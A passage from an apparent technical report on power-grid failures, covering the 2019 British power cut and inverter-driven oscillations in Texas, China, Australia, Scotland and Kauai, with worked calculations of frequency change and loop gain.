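Some repairs worked. False frequency readings tripped about 700 MW of solar generation in 2016 but none during the Canyon 2 Fire. Some plants now recover faster, and the recordings from Odessa were better than those from earlier events, probably because ERCOT had introduced monitoring requirements. A few plants supported voltage during the Angeles Forest fault much as NERC recommended. Using inverters therefore did not make a widespread loss of solar output inevitable.

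The main pattern nevertheless continued. The 2022 Odessa event, two years after San Fernando, produced the largest solar loss in the table, and NERC had already reported every cause identified in Utah in 2023. In 2025, nine years after the Blue Cut fire, NERC used its highest level of alert, which indicates that it did not consider the problem solved.

The size of each loss is a poor measure of how the fleet is changing. The Angeles Forest event cut solar output in CAISO's area by about 12 per cent, the 2021 Odessa event cut it by 25 per cent in ERCOT's area, and the Utah event cut it by 57 per cent in the affected PacifiCorp area. These figures do not show that plants became steadily worse, because the areas differ greatly in size and much of PacifiCorp's solar capacity was near the fault.

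The type of fault also affects how much solar output is lost. During the San Fernando event, a fault between single phases and the ground reduced solar output by 205 MW. About three minutes later, a nearby fault on all three phases reduced it by 1,000 MW. A year without a large loss may therefore mean that inverters have improved, or only that no severe fault occurred near many solar plants on a sunny day.

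A fairer test would compare how similar plants respond to similar faults before and after their settings change. The new recording and reporting standards should make such comparisons much easier, but owners are still installing the equipment. Batteries also connect through inverters, and their capacity is growing quickly. They can be charging when a fault occurs, so their failure may remove demand instead of supply. Investigators will need to count both kinds of loss to judge whether the rules are working.

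## The British power cut of August 2019

Lightning struck a power line north of London at 16:52 on Friday 9 August 2019. Relays cleared the fault in less than a tenth of a second, but within 80 seconds other relays had cut off about 1.1 million customers. All of them had power again within 45 minutes. Rail services took much longer to recover, with major delays into Sunday, according to the UK Government's *GB power system* (2019).

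Unlike in the North American solar events, frequency in Britain fell far enough for one plant's trip to cause another's. The fault removed several sources of power within about a second, and the resulting fall in frequency disconnected more generators and finally customers.

### The sequence of trips

National Grid ESO, the company that then balanced supply and demand on the British grid, gives the fullest timeline in its *Technical Report on the events of 9 August 2019* (2019). Demand was about 29,000 MW, and the company held enough automatic reserve to cover a sudden loss of 1,000 MW, the largest it expected from any single failure.

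| Time | Event | Generation lost |
|---|---|---|
| 16:52:33.490 | Fault on the 400,000-volt line from Eaton Socon to Wymondley, cleared 74 milliseconds later | None directly |
| About 16:52:33 | Small generators trip on vector shift | About 150 MW |
| 16:52:33.728 to 33.835 | Hornsea offshore wind farm falls from 799 to 62 MW | 737 MW |
| About 16:52:34 | Steam turbine trips at Little Barford, a gas-fired power station | 244 MW |
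| About 16:52:34 | Small generators trip on RoCoF | About 350 MW |
| 16:52:58 | Frequency stops falling at 49.1 Hz | |
| 16:53:31 | First gas turbine trips at Little Barford | 210 MW |
| 16:53:49 | Frequency reaches 48.8 Hz and load shedding begins | |
| 16:53:58 | Staff shut down the second gas turbine | 187 MW |
| 16:57:15 | Frequency returns to 50 Hz | |

The grid lost 1,481 MW in about a second, almost 50% more than its reserve was meant to cover. Batteries, power stations and other contracted providers still stopped the fall in frequency. But frequency had recovered only to about 49.2 Hz when the first gas turbine tripped, and by then no automatic reserve remained. More small generators tripped at 49 Hz, and frequency fell to the first load-shedding threshold.

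Load shedding stopped the decline but was much less effective than intended. Relays disconnected 931 MW of demand, but net demand on the transmission system fell by only about 350 MW. The difference of about 580 MW was probably small generation that disconnected at the same time, much of it on the same local lines as the customers. The energy regulator Ofgem's *9 August 2019 power outage report* (2020) found that some of these generators had been supplying reserve.

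### Hornsea's unstable voltage control

Hornsea One, 120 km off the Yorkshire coast, was still under construction. Two of its three sections were producing 737 MW, close to their combined limit of 800 MW. Its operator, Ørsted, described what happened to them in a statement printed in National Grid ESO's *Appendices to the Technical Report on the events of 9 August 2019* (2019).

The fault briefly lowered the voltage where the wind farm's cables reach the national grid. Equipment onshore responded correctly by supplying reactive power. But as the voltage recovered, the wind farm began absorbing more than 300 Mvar of reactive power, then went back to supplying it. Its active power dropped to 400 MW and returned to 799 MW. The wind farm then began absorbing reactive power again, this time about 560 Mvar, and the voltage on the cables between the turbines fell from 34,000 to 20,000 volts.

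That voltage is 0.59 per unit, so a turbine needs 1 / 0.59, or about 1.7, times its usual current to deliver the same power. This is more than an inverter can normally tolerate, so overcurrent protection shut down all the turbines in the two sections within 107 milliseconds. The nearby 400,000-volt grid had dipped only to about 394,000 volts during the first large swing.

Ørsted blamed a poorly damped electrical resonance at a frequency below the grid's 50 Hz. Damping makes voltage swings die away. With too little damping, reactive power meant to correct a low voltage can arrive late and push the voltage too high, which starts the next swing. A transformer and an offshore circuit were also out of service, which weakened the wind farm's internal network and made each change in reactive power affect voltage more.

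Ofgem found that the turbines' controllers had reacted incorrectly and become unstable together with the onshore control system. This was a control interaction within a single wind farm. Ørsted at first suspected the onshore reactive-power equipment, then concluded that the equipment had worked as designed.

Ten minutes before the lightning, a 2 per cent change in voltage had set off a similar oscillation, which died away without shutting anything down. Ørsted identified it only during the investigation. Earlier modelling by Ørsted and the turbine manufacturer had also suggested problems with voltage control at the wind farm's full planned output of 1,200 MW. The two companies had agreed on a software update, which Ørsted had planned to install on 13 August but brought forward to 10 August, the day after the power cut. Ørsted reported that the turbines' controls were stable afterwards.

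A software update that came a few days late does not fully explain the power cut. Earlier simulations had not predicted instability at 800 MW, or a shutdown even at full output. They had shown other problems, but Ørsted had not discussed these with the grid operator. Ofgem found that the operator had relied heavily on the wind farm's own certification. Voltage-control tests at full capacity were still outstanding.

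### Disagreeing speed sensors at Little Barford

Little Barford was much closer to the fault, since it connects to the grid at Eaton Socon, one end of the struck line. The station has two gas turbines, whose exhaust heat makes steam for a third turbine. Three independent sensors measured the steam turbine's speed. Just after the fault, their readings differed by more than the control system allowed, so it shut the turbine down.

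The sensors were all measuring the same turbine, so at least one reading must have been wrong. Stopping a turbine is reasonable when its control system cannot determine its speed, but this shutdown removed 244 MW from the grid.

RWE, the owner, also recorded alarms from two backup power supplies about a quarter of a second before the shutdown sequence began. RWE suspected that the disturbance had made them switch to battery power, but it found that they had worked properly and did not believe they had caused the trip. Nobody had explained the conflicting speed readings when Ofgem reported in January 2020.

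The cause of the later losses at the station is clearer. With the steam turbine stopped, its steam flowed through a bypass into the condenser. Pressure in the bypass rose too high, for reasons RWE had not established. The first gas turbine then tripped automatically, almost a minute after the steam turbine. Staff shut down the second gas turbine about 27 seconds later because the pressure was still too high.

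### Why the loss-of-mains relays tripped

Loss-of-mains relays disconnected the small generators, although none of these generators had been cut off from the main grid. The two types of relay responded to different effects of the disturbance.

A generator that becomes isolated from the grid suddenly carries a different load, which shifts the timing of its voltage wave. Vector-shift relays commonly tripped when the wave suddenly shifted by more than 6 degrees, which at 50 Hz is a third of a millisecond in a 20-millisecond cycle. A short circuit on a transmission line also shifts the wave, most strongly nearby. About 8,500 MW of small generation had these relays, so the estimated loss of 150 MW was less than 2% of that capacity.

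The other type measures RoCoF. An isolated section of network usually has little inertia, so even a slight imbalance changes its frequency quickly. If its generators store 50 MW·s of kinetic energy and produce 0.25 MW less than demand, the formula gives 0.25 × 50 / (2 × 50), or 0.125 Hz per second. Many older relays in Britain were set to trip at this rate. They could detect isolation even when local supply and demand almost matched, but a large enough loss could also make frequency across the whole country change that fast.

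Before the RoCoF relays operated, the grid had lost 150 + 737 + 244 = 1,131 MW. The technical report gives its inertia as 210,000 MW·s, so

RoCoF = 1,131 × 50 / (2 × 210,000) ≈ 0.135 Hz per second

This rate is only slightly above the relay setting of 0.125 Hz per second. With its inertia at the time, the grid could have lost 1,050 MW before reaching that setting, and it lost 81 MW more. The rate would have been 0.117 Hz per second if only the vector-shift trips had been avoided, or 0.106 if only the steam turbine's trip had been.

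These rates are averages for the whole grid, based on an estimate of its inertia. But *An Analysis of the August 9th 2019 GB Transmission System Frequency Incident* (MacIver, Bell and Nedd, 2021) reports a similar result from a simulation that closely matched the recorded frequency. In the simulation without the 150 MW of vector-shift trips, the RoCoF relays did not operate, and frequency stayed above 49.5 Hz even after both gas turbines had stopped.

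On 1 July, five weeks before the power cut, the cable from Belgium failed while importing 1,000 MW. The grid had 201,000 MW·s of inertia at the time, so the formula gives 0.124 Hz per second, just below the relay setting. Frequency stayed above 49.5 Hz.

### Whether the losses were independent

National Grid ESO's technical report says that the losses at Hornsea and Little Barford occurred "independently of one another", though both coincided with the lightning strike. In its appendices, the company counted Hornsea, Little Barford and the vector-shift trips as three separate failures. On that count, there were more failures than the N-1 criterion required the grid to withstand. *What does the power outage on 9 August 2019 tell us* (Bialek, 2020) likewise describes an "N-2" event and says that the system responded as designed.

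Five days after the power cut, Keith Bell, an engineer at the University of Strathclyde, asked in a UKERC commentary whether the two losses were independent random events or were connected. He suggested lightning as a possible influence.

Probably neither loss caused the other. Hornsea's shutdown alone would have lowered frequency by about 0.02 Hz in the following quarter of a second, or 0.04 per cent of its normal value. Such a small change seems unlikely to have made speed sensors on one turbine disagree. The recorded times cannot settle the question, because RWE could align the station's clock with the grid operator's only to within half a second.

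It is much less plausible that both losses were independent of the fault. *What can we learn from August 9th?* (Bell, 2020) notes that a large source of power trips almost every day in Britain. If such trips came at random, once a day on average, the chance of one in the second after a particular fault would be about 1 in 86,000, and the chance of two would be less than 1 in 7 billion. Ørsted's recordings also trace Hornsea's oscillation directly to the fault. The evidence for Little Barford is circumstantial, but Ofgem's preliminary view was that the fault had caused the false speed readings. *What happened on August 9th* (Bell, 2020) concludes that the drop in voltage triggered both losses.

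The same fault exposed separate weaknesses in the two plants. Because the plants shared neither a design nor a setting, this was not a common-mode trip in the usual sense. The vector-shift trips were common-mode, because many generators had similar relays and experienced the same jump in angle.

The remaining losses depended on earlier ones. The RoCoF relays tripped because Hornsea, Little Barford and the vector-shift trips had all contributed to a fall in frequency. The first gas turbine tripped because the steam turbine had stopped. Losing that gas turbine helped push frequency down to 49 Hz, where more small generators disconnected.

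Because the initial losses had a common trigger, it made more sense to ensure that plants could ride through an ordinary fault than to hold more reserve, which customers would have had to pay for all year. More reserve would have been the obvious remedy if the losses had been unrelated accidents. British rules already required transmission-connected generators to ride through such faults, and Bell called the requirement essential for preventing a "common mode" loss.

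Ofgem also found that a fault on one double-circuit line in north-east England could have started a similar chain of trips, without two large plants failing separately. The fault would have disconnected a group of power stations exporting 969 MW, and vector-shift trips would have increased the loss enough to operate the RoCoF relays, bringing the total to at least 1,600 MW. The grid operator did not always hold reserve for such combinations. It weighed their cost against their likelihood and took more precautions when the risk was higher, for instance during lightning. Ofgem found no breach by the operator that had caused the power cut, but said the operator had left only a narrow margin for error.

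### How much small generation tripped

Published estimates of the small generation lost range from 462 to about 1,500 MW, partly because they cover different periods.

| Estimate | What it covers | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 462 MW | Losses that local network companies could identify | Company records |
| About 500 MW | Loss-of-mains trips in the first second or so | Increased flow from the transmission system to local networks |
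| 580 MW | The same trips | Simulation of the recorded frequency |
| 1,300 to 1,500 MW | The whole event | Ofgem's combined estimate |

Most local network companies recorded generation only every half-hour, too infrequently to show when a generator had tripped. They also could not tell which type of relay had operated unless the generator's owner told them. National Grid ESO therefore used simulation to estimate that vector-shift relays had tripped 150 MW, and attributed the rest of the 500 MW to RoCoF. An error in the first figure would produce an equal and opposite error in the second.

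Trips later in the event were harder to measure because demand disconnected at the same time. Investigators inferred from the frequency that the grid had a net loss of about 200 MW at 49 Hz. Because trains and some other customers also disconnected at this point, more than 200 MW of generation must have tripped. The 580 MW that apparently disconnected during load shedding is also a difference between two estimates.

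Ofgem thought that small generators might have accounted for more of the lost power than the large ones, Hornsea and Little Barford. Some of the small generators may have had internal settings that neither their owners nor the local network companies knew about, much like the wind farms in South Australia.

### Whether more reserve would have prevented load shedding

Reserve providers contracted to respond within 10 seconds delivered 17 per cent less than they should have, and those contracted to respond within 30 seconds delivered 14 per cent less. Ofgem nevertheless did not believe that full delivery would have prevented load shedding. MacIver and colleagues disagreed. In their simulation, full delivery kept frequency above 49 Hz, so the next group of small generators did not trip.

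A rough calculation supports the simulation. The grid had lost an estimated 1,870 MW before frequency reached 49 Hz, made up of 1,561 MW at the start, the output of the first gas turbine, and a gradual, unexplained decline of about 100 MW. The calculation assumes that demand falls by 2.5 per cent for each 1 Hz drop in frequency, or by 725 MW at 49 Hz. Providers delivered about 1,078 MW of the 1,338 MW they were contracted to supply.

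Actual delivery: 1,078 + 725 = 1,803 MW

Full delivery: 1,338 + 725 = 2,063 MW

The first total is slightly too small to replace 1,870 MW, and the second is more than enough. The result depends heavily on how strongly demand responds to frequency. Australia's grid operator had recently reduced its assumption to 1 per cent per hertz, and with that value full delivery would not have been enough either. MacIver and colleagues tried weaker responses for Britain, but none reproduced the recorded frequency well.

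The changing generation mix mattered mainly because much of the new capacity came from small generators with sensitive settings, and because large wind farms depended on control software that the grid operator did not fully understand. Wind power was not short that day, its variability did not cause the event, and inertia was within its normal range.

### The trains that shut themselves down

The most disruptive failure was in equipment that drew power from the grid. About 60 trains of two closely related Siemens types, run by Govia Thameslink Railway, stopped when frequency fell below 49 Hz, although their overhead lines stayed live. The trains shared one threshold, as Germany's solar inverters did at 50.2 Hz. Their shutdown slightly helped the grid by reducing demand, but it blocked busy routes into London during the Friday rush hour.

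According to the rail company's review, also in the appendices, the trains should have kept running for short periods down to 48.5 Hz, but Siemens had designed them around a note in a European standard that permitted disconnection at 49 Hz. The trains should still have been easy to restart, but their controls went into an unintended permanent lockout.

On trains with older software, drivers could clear the lockout by restarting the train from its battery, which took about ten minutes. A newer version had removed this option, so about 30 trains had to wait for a technician with a laptop, and only 17 technicians were available at first. Ofgem's figures are lower, with 29 trains stranded and 22 needing a technician. Rail companies cancelled 371 services completely and 220 in part.

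Siemens began work on a software change that would let the trains restart by themselves once frequency rose above 49.5 Hz. Some other critical sites lost supply, including Newcastle airport and two hospitals that load shedding disconnected. Their backup generators worked. Bell reported that an oil refinery and a chemicals plant took several weeks to return to full operation.

### The warning from May 2008

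British engineers had known for eleven years that small generators could trip at 49 Hz. On 27 May 2008, two large power sources failed almost together and load shedding operated, as it would in 2019. Small generators also tripped at 49 Hz that day, according to MacIver and colleagues.

The official review of the 2008 event recommended a clear frequency range for small generators and changes to existing settings where feasible. The rules were revised in 2010, and the industry dealt with more than 4,000 MW of capacity at risk. It judged the remainder too small to justify the effort. The wider range remained a recommendation for the smallest generators until 2019.

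National Grid ESO told a government committee, based on information available on 28 August 2019, that the lessons of 2008 had been properly implemented. It saw no clear evidence that small generators generally lacked resilience to changes in frequency, apart from the known problem with loss-of-mains relays. In its technical report, published nine days later, it described the trips at 49 Hz but said that such behaviour "has not previously been observed". This conflicts with the account by MacIver and colleagues. In their simulation, frequency stayed just above the load-shedding threshold when nothing tripped at 49 Hz, but they considered the margin too small to draw a definite conclusion.

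### Payments, new relay settings and less inertia

Ofgem's *Companies pay £10.5 million over 9 August power cut* announced that the owners of Hornsea One and Little Barford had each agreed to pay £4.5 million into a fund for energy customers. Two local network companies paid a combined £1.5 million because they had reconnected customers without waiting for permission, which could have endangered the recovery. The payments were voluntary and Ofgem made no formal ruling on the breaches, but Hornsea's owner acknowledged that the wind farm had not met the ride-through rule.

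A programme to replace the loss-of-mains settings had begun a few months before the power cut. It paid owners to stop using vector shift and to raise the RoCoF setting, generally to 1 Hz per second. National Grid ESO's *Window One Report* records 1,933 approved applications in the first round, covering 4,352 MW at a cost of about £6 million. That is roughly £1,400 per megawatt. The *Window 3 Report*, also from National Grid ESO, records another 943 approvals, for 1,457 MW. By July 2020, owners had changed the settings at more than 4,000 installations with almost 8,000 MW of capacity, out of an estimated 11,000 MW at risk.

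The remaining sites were harder to reach, and National Grid ESO's *Window 5 Report* noted that a significant number were still outstanding. The new settings became compulsory for most older generators on 1 September 2022. The programme no longer accepts funding applications, but SP Energy Networks' *Accelerated Loss of Mains Change Programme* warns owners that they must still declare whether they comply and may face enforcement if they do not.

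The higher settings allow Britain to run with much less inertia. Ofgem approved lowering the minimum from 140,000 to 120,000 MW·s under the 2023 edition of an annual risk report (Ofgem, *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025 Authority Decision*, 2026). The industry introduced these reports after the 2019 power cut. At 120,000 MW·s, a sudden loss of 600 MW would trip relays set to 0.125 Hz per second, while relays set to 1 Hz per second would trip only at 4,800 MW.

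The next reduction has been more contentious. The National Energy System Operator (NESO), which now runs the grid, proposed lowering the minimum to 102,000 MW·s and adding 200 MW of fast reserve, and argued that this would not materially increase the remaining risk. According to Ofgem's *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025*, only about a third of the fifteen organisations that responded to a consultation supported the lower minimum, while others questioned the methods and asked for more transparency. Bell (2026) examined the proposal independently in *Review of NESO's frequency containment provisions*. According to Ofgem's summary, Bell found the general approach sound, but the validation not detailed enough and the frequency model simplified.

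With 102,000 MW·s of inertia, the largest loss that British rules treat as normal, 1,320 MW, would produce a RoCoF of about 0.32 Hz per second. Relays with the new setting should not trip, but any still on the old one would. Under its existing policy, NESO also accepts some risk from simultaneous losses, because it does not take extra action to secure the grid against all of them.

The assessment of the 2025 proposal took so long that NESO did not have time to prepare a 2026 report, according to Energy Live News' *NESO misses key grid-risk reports as scrutiny of operator deepens*. Ofgem suspended the requirement for that year, and its *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2026 Authority Decision* (2026) set a deadline of 1 April 2027 for the next report.

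## Oscillations between inverters, 2009 to 2025

The unstable voltage control at Hornsea in 2019 involved controllers within one wind farm. Similar oscillations can involve several power plants with different owners and manufacturers. Even if nothing has tripped, controllers that each work as designed can together make voltage or power swing several times a second.

Engineers call such oscillations subsynchronous when they are slower than the grid's own 50 or 60 Hz. *Real-World Subsynchronous Oscillation Events in Power Grids* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2022), a survey by a task force of the engineering association IEEE, describes nineteen cases from 2007 to 2021 that involved wind or solar plants. Four occurred on lines with series capacitors (explained below), and the survey classes the other fifteen as problems of weak grids. Older technology can oscillate too. In North Dakota in 1977,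 the current control of a direct-current link amplified an 11.5 Hz twisting motion in the shaft of a nearby steam generator.

### How a correction becomes an oscillation

When an inverter supplies reactive power to correct a low voltage, it also changes the voltage to which neighbouring controllers respond. The strength of this feedback is called the loop gain, which is the size of the correction divided by the size of the change that prompted it. Take a 100 MW plant that changes its reactive power by 3 per unit for each per unit of voltage, at a point where the grid's short-circuit strength is 1,000 megavolt-amperes. If voltage falls by 1 per cent, the plant supplies

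3 × 0.01 × 100 = 3 Mvar

which raises the voltage by about 3 / 1,000, or 0.3 per cent. The loop gain is 0.3. Four such plants at the same point together supply 12 Mvar and raise the voltage by 1.2 per cent, so their combined loop gain is 1.2.

A loop gain above 1 does no harm if the plants respond instantly. They reduce the error as it appears, and a lasting drop of 1 per cent shrinks to 1 / (1 + 1.2), or about 0.45 per cent. Delay changes the result. Suppose that the plants respond to the voltage of 50 milliseconds earlier, and that a brief dip of 1 per cent has ended by the time they act:

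| Time after the dip | Voltage error with one plant | Voltage error with four plants |
|---|---|---|
| 0 milliseconds | −1% | −1% |
| 50 milliseconds | +0.3% | +1.2% |
| 100 milliseconds | −0.09% | −1.44% |
| 150 milliseconds | +0.03% | +1.73% |

The error soon disappears with one plant but grows with four. Because it changes direction every 50 milliseconds, the voltage oscillates at 10 Hz. Testing each plant alone would not have revealed the problem.

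The example puts all four plants at one point, gives them the same delay and ignores their active power, which also affects voltage on a weak grid. Real controllers filter their measurements and respond gradually, which weakens their reaction to fast swings but adds delay. Plants that are farther apart affect one another less. The oscillations also stop growing eventually, when inverters reach their current limits or relays disconnect equipment. An outside disturbance that repeats regularly, such as the power swings of AI training, can make a grid oscillate even if its controllers are well tuned.

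Delay also helps to explain why theory and experience seemed to disagree. Studies had found that faster voltage control makes an inverter more stable on a weak grid, but ERCOT found that slowing the voltage control could reduce a 4 Hz oscillation at a Texas wind plant in 2011. Cheng and colleagues point out that the studies concerned controllers inside the inverter, where delay is negligible. The Texas plant had a central controller that sent commands to its turbines. In a simple model with a delay of 0.1 seconds, raising the gain of such a controller produced oscillations at 2 to 4.6 Hz, depending on the controller's design. The model does not explain why the real oscillations were worse at high output.

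The phase-locked loop can create similar feedback on a weak grid, where the inverter's own current shifts the voltage angle. A fast loop follows these shifts closely and changes the current again. Research reviewed by Cheng and colleagues suggests that a fast loop can oscillate alone or with the inverter's current control, while a slow one can interact with the slower power and voltage controls, typically below 10 Hz.

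### The impedance test

A real controller responds differently at different frequencies, so a single loop gain cannot describe it. Engineers instead add a small ripple of known frequency to the voltage at a plant's connection and record the resulting ripple in the current. Voltage divided by current gives the plant's impedance at that frequency. They repeat the measurement over a range of frequencies, do the same for the grid, and calculate

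L = Z(grid) / Z(plant)

L is a loop gain that also includes timing. Its size is the strength of the correction relative to the original ripple, and its angle represents the delay. Each value of L is a point on a plane. At −1, the correction is as large as the ripple, but the delay has reversed it, so it reinforces the ripple instead of opposing it.

As frequency increases, the values of L trace a curve. Under the Nyquist criterion, if the curve encircles −1 clockwise, the plant and the grid will oscillate together at about the frequency where the curve passes around that point. If the curve passes close to −1 without encircling it, oscillations will die away slowly. In the example above, a pure delay changes the angle of L but not its size, so the curve is a circle. With one plant, the circle has a radius of 0.3 and −1 lies outside it. Adding three more plants increases the radius to 1.2,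 so the circle encloses −1.

The standard test assumes that the grid is stable without the plant and that the plant would be stable on an ideally strong grid. It also applies only to small disturbances, so it cannot show what happens when a severe fault pushes an inverter to its current limit.

### South Texas and Xinjiang

The inductance of a long transmission line limits how much power the line can carry. Grid companies sometimes put capacitors in series with the line to cancel part of this effect. But the capacitors and the inductance can exchange energy at a natural frequency below the grid's frequency. Resistance normally makes this exchange die away.

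In South Texas in 2009, a fault disconnected one end of a line serving 680 MW of wind plants. This left the plants connected only through series capacitors, which now cancelled about 80 per cent of the line's inductive effect. Large currents at 20 to 30 Hz appeared within 150 milliseconds and damaged the capacitors and the turbines' protective circuits.

The turbines' generators were connected directly to the grid, and inverters controlled the current in their rotors. In a generator of this type, a current below the grid's frequency creates a magnetic field that turns more slowly than the rotor. The difference in speed, called slip, determines the resistance that the rotor presents to the current:

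slip = 1 − rotor speed / field speed

With a rotor speed of 0.75 per unit and a field speed of 0.70, slip is about −0.07. Seen from the grid, the rotor's resistance is divided by slip, so it becomes about −14 times its real value. Negative resistance adds energy to an oscillation instead of removing it. The inverters' current control made the problem worse by increasing the effective rotor resistance. This interaction was between controllers and the network, so it did not require several plants to respond to one another.

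ERCOT temporarily relied on a relay to disconnect the wind plants if the oscillation returned. The line's owner later reduced the compensation from 50 to 30 per cent, and the wind plants installed controls that damp the oscillation. In 2017, three similar oscillations occurred on another Texas line, although engineers had studied all its wind plants and the plants had damping controls. The oscillations continued until the wind plants tripped or the capacitors were automatically bypassed. Cheng and colleagues partly blame inaccurate simulation models. Engineers needed a year to reproduce the problem and design an acceptable fix.

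Oscillations can start without a fault. In Minnesota in 2007, routine switching left a wind plant connected through series capacitors, and current rose from under 100 to about 1,000 amperes in 0.3 seconds. Planners had checked nearby gas turbines for this risk but assumed wind turbines were not susceptible. In northern China, engineers recorded 58 oscillations at 6 to 9 Hz in the year from December 2012, while the wind plants' network was operating normally.

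The oscillation near Hami, in China's Xinjiang region, on 1 July 2015 had a different mechanism and a wider effect. Wind turbines there sent all their power through inverters, and long lines connected them to the main grid. The wind turbines began to oscillate at 30 Hz, which matched a natural twisting frequency of the steam-turbine shafts at a coal-fired station that Cheng and colleagues put 48 km away. Relays disconnected the station's generators to protect the shafts. A direct-current link that exported power from the region cut its transfer from 4,500 to 3,000 MW.

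This oscillation could appear when the wind plants were at about 5 per cent of capacity, whereas most oscillations on weak grids are worst when plants produce a lot of power. Researchers suspected poorly designed phase-locked loops, and later simulations showed that such a loop can cause twisting vibrations in a steam generator's shaft. The coal-fired units had relays to protect against these vibrations, and the relays correctly tripped the units, although the fault was in the behaviour of other plants.

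### Five solar farms, then three, in West Murray

The West Murray zone in north-western Victoria has abundant sun and wind but is far from large synchronous generators. AEMO's *Analysis of Sub-synchronous Oscillations in West Murray Zone Power System in Australia* (2025) describes an 8 Hz voltage oscillation there in 2018 that involved five solar farms and began when a nearby transmission circuit disconnected. Cheng and colleagues report a similar oscillation as early as 2015.

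AEMO tested its simulations against the real grid in 2019. In the simulations, the oscillation shrank when fewer inverters were online. Some plants supplied more reactive power as voltage rose, which reinforced the swing, and others did the opposite. The manufacturer eventually changed the inverters' phase-locked loops and added a faster correction of reactive current. In the meantime, AEMO had to restrict inverter plants in the area from September 2019 to April 2020, according to its *PMU Cost Benefit Analysis for NSW region* (2022). That document argues for more high-speed measurements, because without them control room operators could not tell whether the grid was secure.

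A second oscillation appeared in August 2020. AEMO's *Sub-Synchronous Oscillations in the West Murray Area* (2021) gives its frequency as 16 to 19 Hz and its usual peak-to-peak size as about 0.5 per cent of voltage. Episodes lasted from a few tens of seconds to several minutes and could start without any disturbance on the network. On 16 November 2021 the oscillation reached 4 per cent at one substation, according to AEMO's *Intermittent Power System Oscillations Update* (2021). AEMO's incident report, *West Murray Zone power system oscillations*, puts the duration of that day's oscillation at about 37 minutes.

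Finding the cause took years. AEMO first reported in its *West Murray Zone power system oscillations March 2023 update* (2023) that the oscillations tended to begin when sunlight changed. AEMO and the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory then applied the impedance test to three solar farms near the largest swings.

When they tested each farm separately on a simulated weak grid in low sunlight, it became unstable at a short-circuit ratio of 2.5 or less. This could not explain the real oscillation, because the grid at all three farms was considerably stronger. The answer emerged when they tested the farms on a model of the whole area:

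| Farms 1 and 2 | Farm 3 | Oscillation at 17 Hz |
|---|---|---|
| Strong sunlight | Low sunlight | Dies away |
| Disconnected | Low sunlight | Dies away slowly |
| Low sunlight | Low sunlight | Continues |
| Low sunlight | Disconnected | None |

In low sunlight, farms 1 and 2 tended to oscillate at 23 Hz, but the oscillation was well damped. Connecting farm 3 lowered the frequency to 17 Hz and removed the damping. As in the worked example, connecting more plants made an oscillation persist that would otherwise have died away. Farm 3 was essential to the sustained oscillation, and farm 1 contributed more than farm 2. In strong sunlight, farms 1 and 2 both improved stability.

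This result also shows a weakness of the short-circuit ratio, which measures the grid's strength only at its normal frequency of 50 Hz. The neighbouring inverters changed the grid's strength at other frequencies. The owner of farm 3 worked with AEMO, the local network company and the inverter manufacturer to change the farm's controls. After the change, the farm no longer tended to oscillate at 17 Hz in simulations, and AEMO reports that the new controls have worked as expected.

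### Scotland and the dispute over one plant

On 24 August 2021, voltage in the north of Scotland oscillated at about 8 Hz. *System Oscillation Experience in the GB System*, Zhou's 2024 presentation for the British grid operator, describes two episodes of 20 to 25 seconds, about half an hour apart. The swings reached 35,000 volts above and below normal on the 400,000-volt network, or almost 9 per cent. Each swing was far too fast for operators to counter, but they could still change the conditions that allowed it. Cheng and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the problem eased after some conventional power stations came back into service, and that engineers were still investigating the cause.

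Oscillations at about 8 Hz returned on five days in June and July 2023. This time they tripped generation, an interconnector, a direct-current link and, in one case, a transmission circuit, though no customers lost power. The operator kept more synchronous strength in Scotland, restricted planned switching when demand was low and bought enough reserve to cover a sudden loss of up to 1,800 MW. Investigators identified one asset, which the operator did not name, as the largest contributor. Its owner changed the controller settings, and no further undamped oscillations had occurred by Zhou's presentation in March 2024.

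The operator said that the 2023 oscillations were not linked to inertia, short-circuit strength, high wind output or decarbonisation in general. Later accounts give inverters a larger role. *Oscillation Events in the GB Power System* (Kawal, 2026) attributes several British events between 2021 and 2023 to control interactions, badly tuned controllers and problems with phase-locked loops. Henderson, MacLeod and colleagues, engineers from ScottishPower companies and NESO, write that oscillations in central and southern Scotland are likely due to the large number of inverter plants connected there.

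These statements conflict less than they seem to. One badly set controller can be the main cause of an oscillation even if its neighbours affect how large it becomes, as in West Murray. The accounts may also describe different oscillations, since the 2021 event was centred farther north. NESO is right that oscillations of this general kind also occur on grids dominated by synchronous generators, but the risk could still increase as inverters replace those generators.

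### The oscillation that accompanied a rescue on Kauai

The clearest account of a control interaction comes from Kauai, a Hawaiian island with about 73,000 people. At 5:30 on the morning of 21 November 2021, an oil-fired power station tripped while supplying 60.6 per cent of demand. Batteries at four solar plants increased their output within about 50 milliseconds and stopped the fall in frequency. Only 3.7 per cent of demand was disconnected, which the utility attributed to a load-shedding relay that should not have operated.

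As the batteries responded, however, power and frequency began to oscillate across the island at 18 to 20 Hz, and continued to do so for about a minute. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Analysis of November 21, 2021, Kaua'i Island Power System 18–20 Hz Oscillations*, knew of no earlier report of inverters driving such an oscillation across an entire transmission system. They used two methods to calculate which plants were adding energy to the oscillations, and both gave the same two plants. One of the methods was well established only for slower oscillations between generators, but a later paper, *A Twin Circuit Theory-Based Framework for Oscillation Event Analysis*, proposed a firmer theoretical basis for this kind of analysis.

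The two plants had grid-following inverters from the same manufacturer. Their feedback involved active power and frequency instead of reactive power and voltage. Each phase-locked loop measured the frequency after a short delay, and the inverter changed its power in response. That change shifted the voltage angle, which altered the next frequency measurement.

Hoke, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Field Verification of Grid-Forming Inverter-Based Power Plant Performance for Transmission System Reliability*, attribute the plants' oscillation to a combination of delay in measuring frequency, a strong power response, a fast phase-locked loop and a weak grid. The loss of the power station had reduced the short-circuit ratio from 4.3 to 3.2 at one plant and from 3.4 to 2.6 at the other. Shah (2023), in *Parallel operation of GFM and GFL IBRs with synchronous machines*, attributes the event to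 a couple of plants being unable to operate below a ratio of 3.5. But one of the two plants was already at 3.4 before the power station was lost, so the ratio alone does not fully explain the oscillation.

The utility had required the inverters to respond to frequency within 50 milliseconds, and the manufacturer met this requirement with an unusually fast phase-locked loop. The requirement was reasonable because turbines respond much more slowly, and Hoke and colleagues think a system of this size without inverters would probably have blacked out. Later simulations showed that the oscillation would have died away with a somewhat slower phase-locked loop, which could still have met the 50-millisecond limit.

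The utility at first used a simpler remedy, changing the inverters' frequency-response setting from 3 to 4 per cent. This reduced their response to any given change in frequency by a quarter. In simulations, the new setting stopped the sustained oscillation, but it also meant that the inverters did less to stabilize the grid's frequency.

### Why secret control code makes prediction difficult

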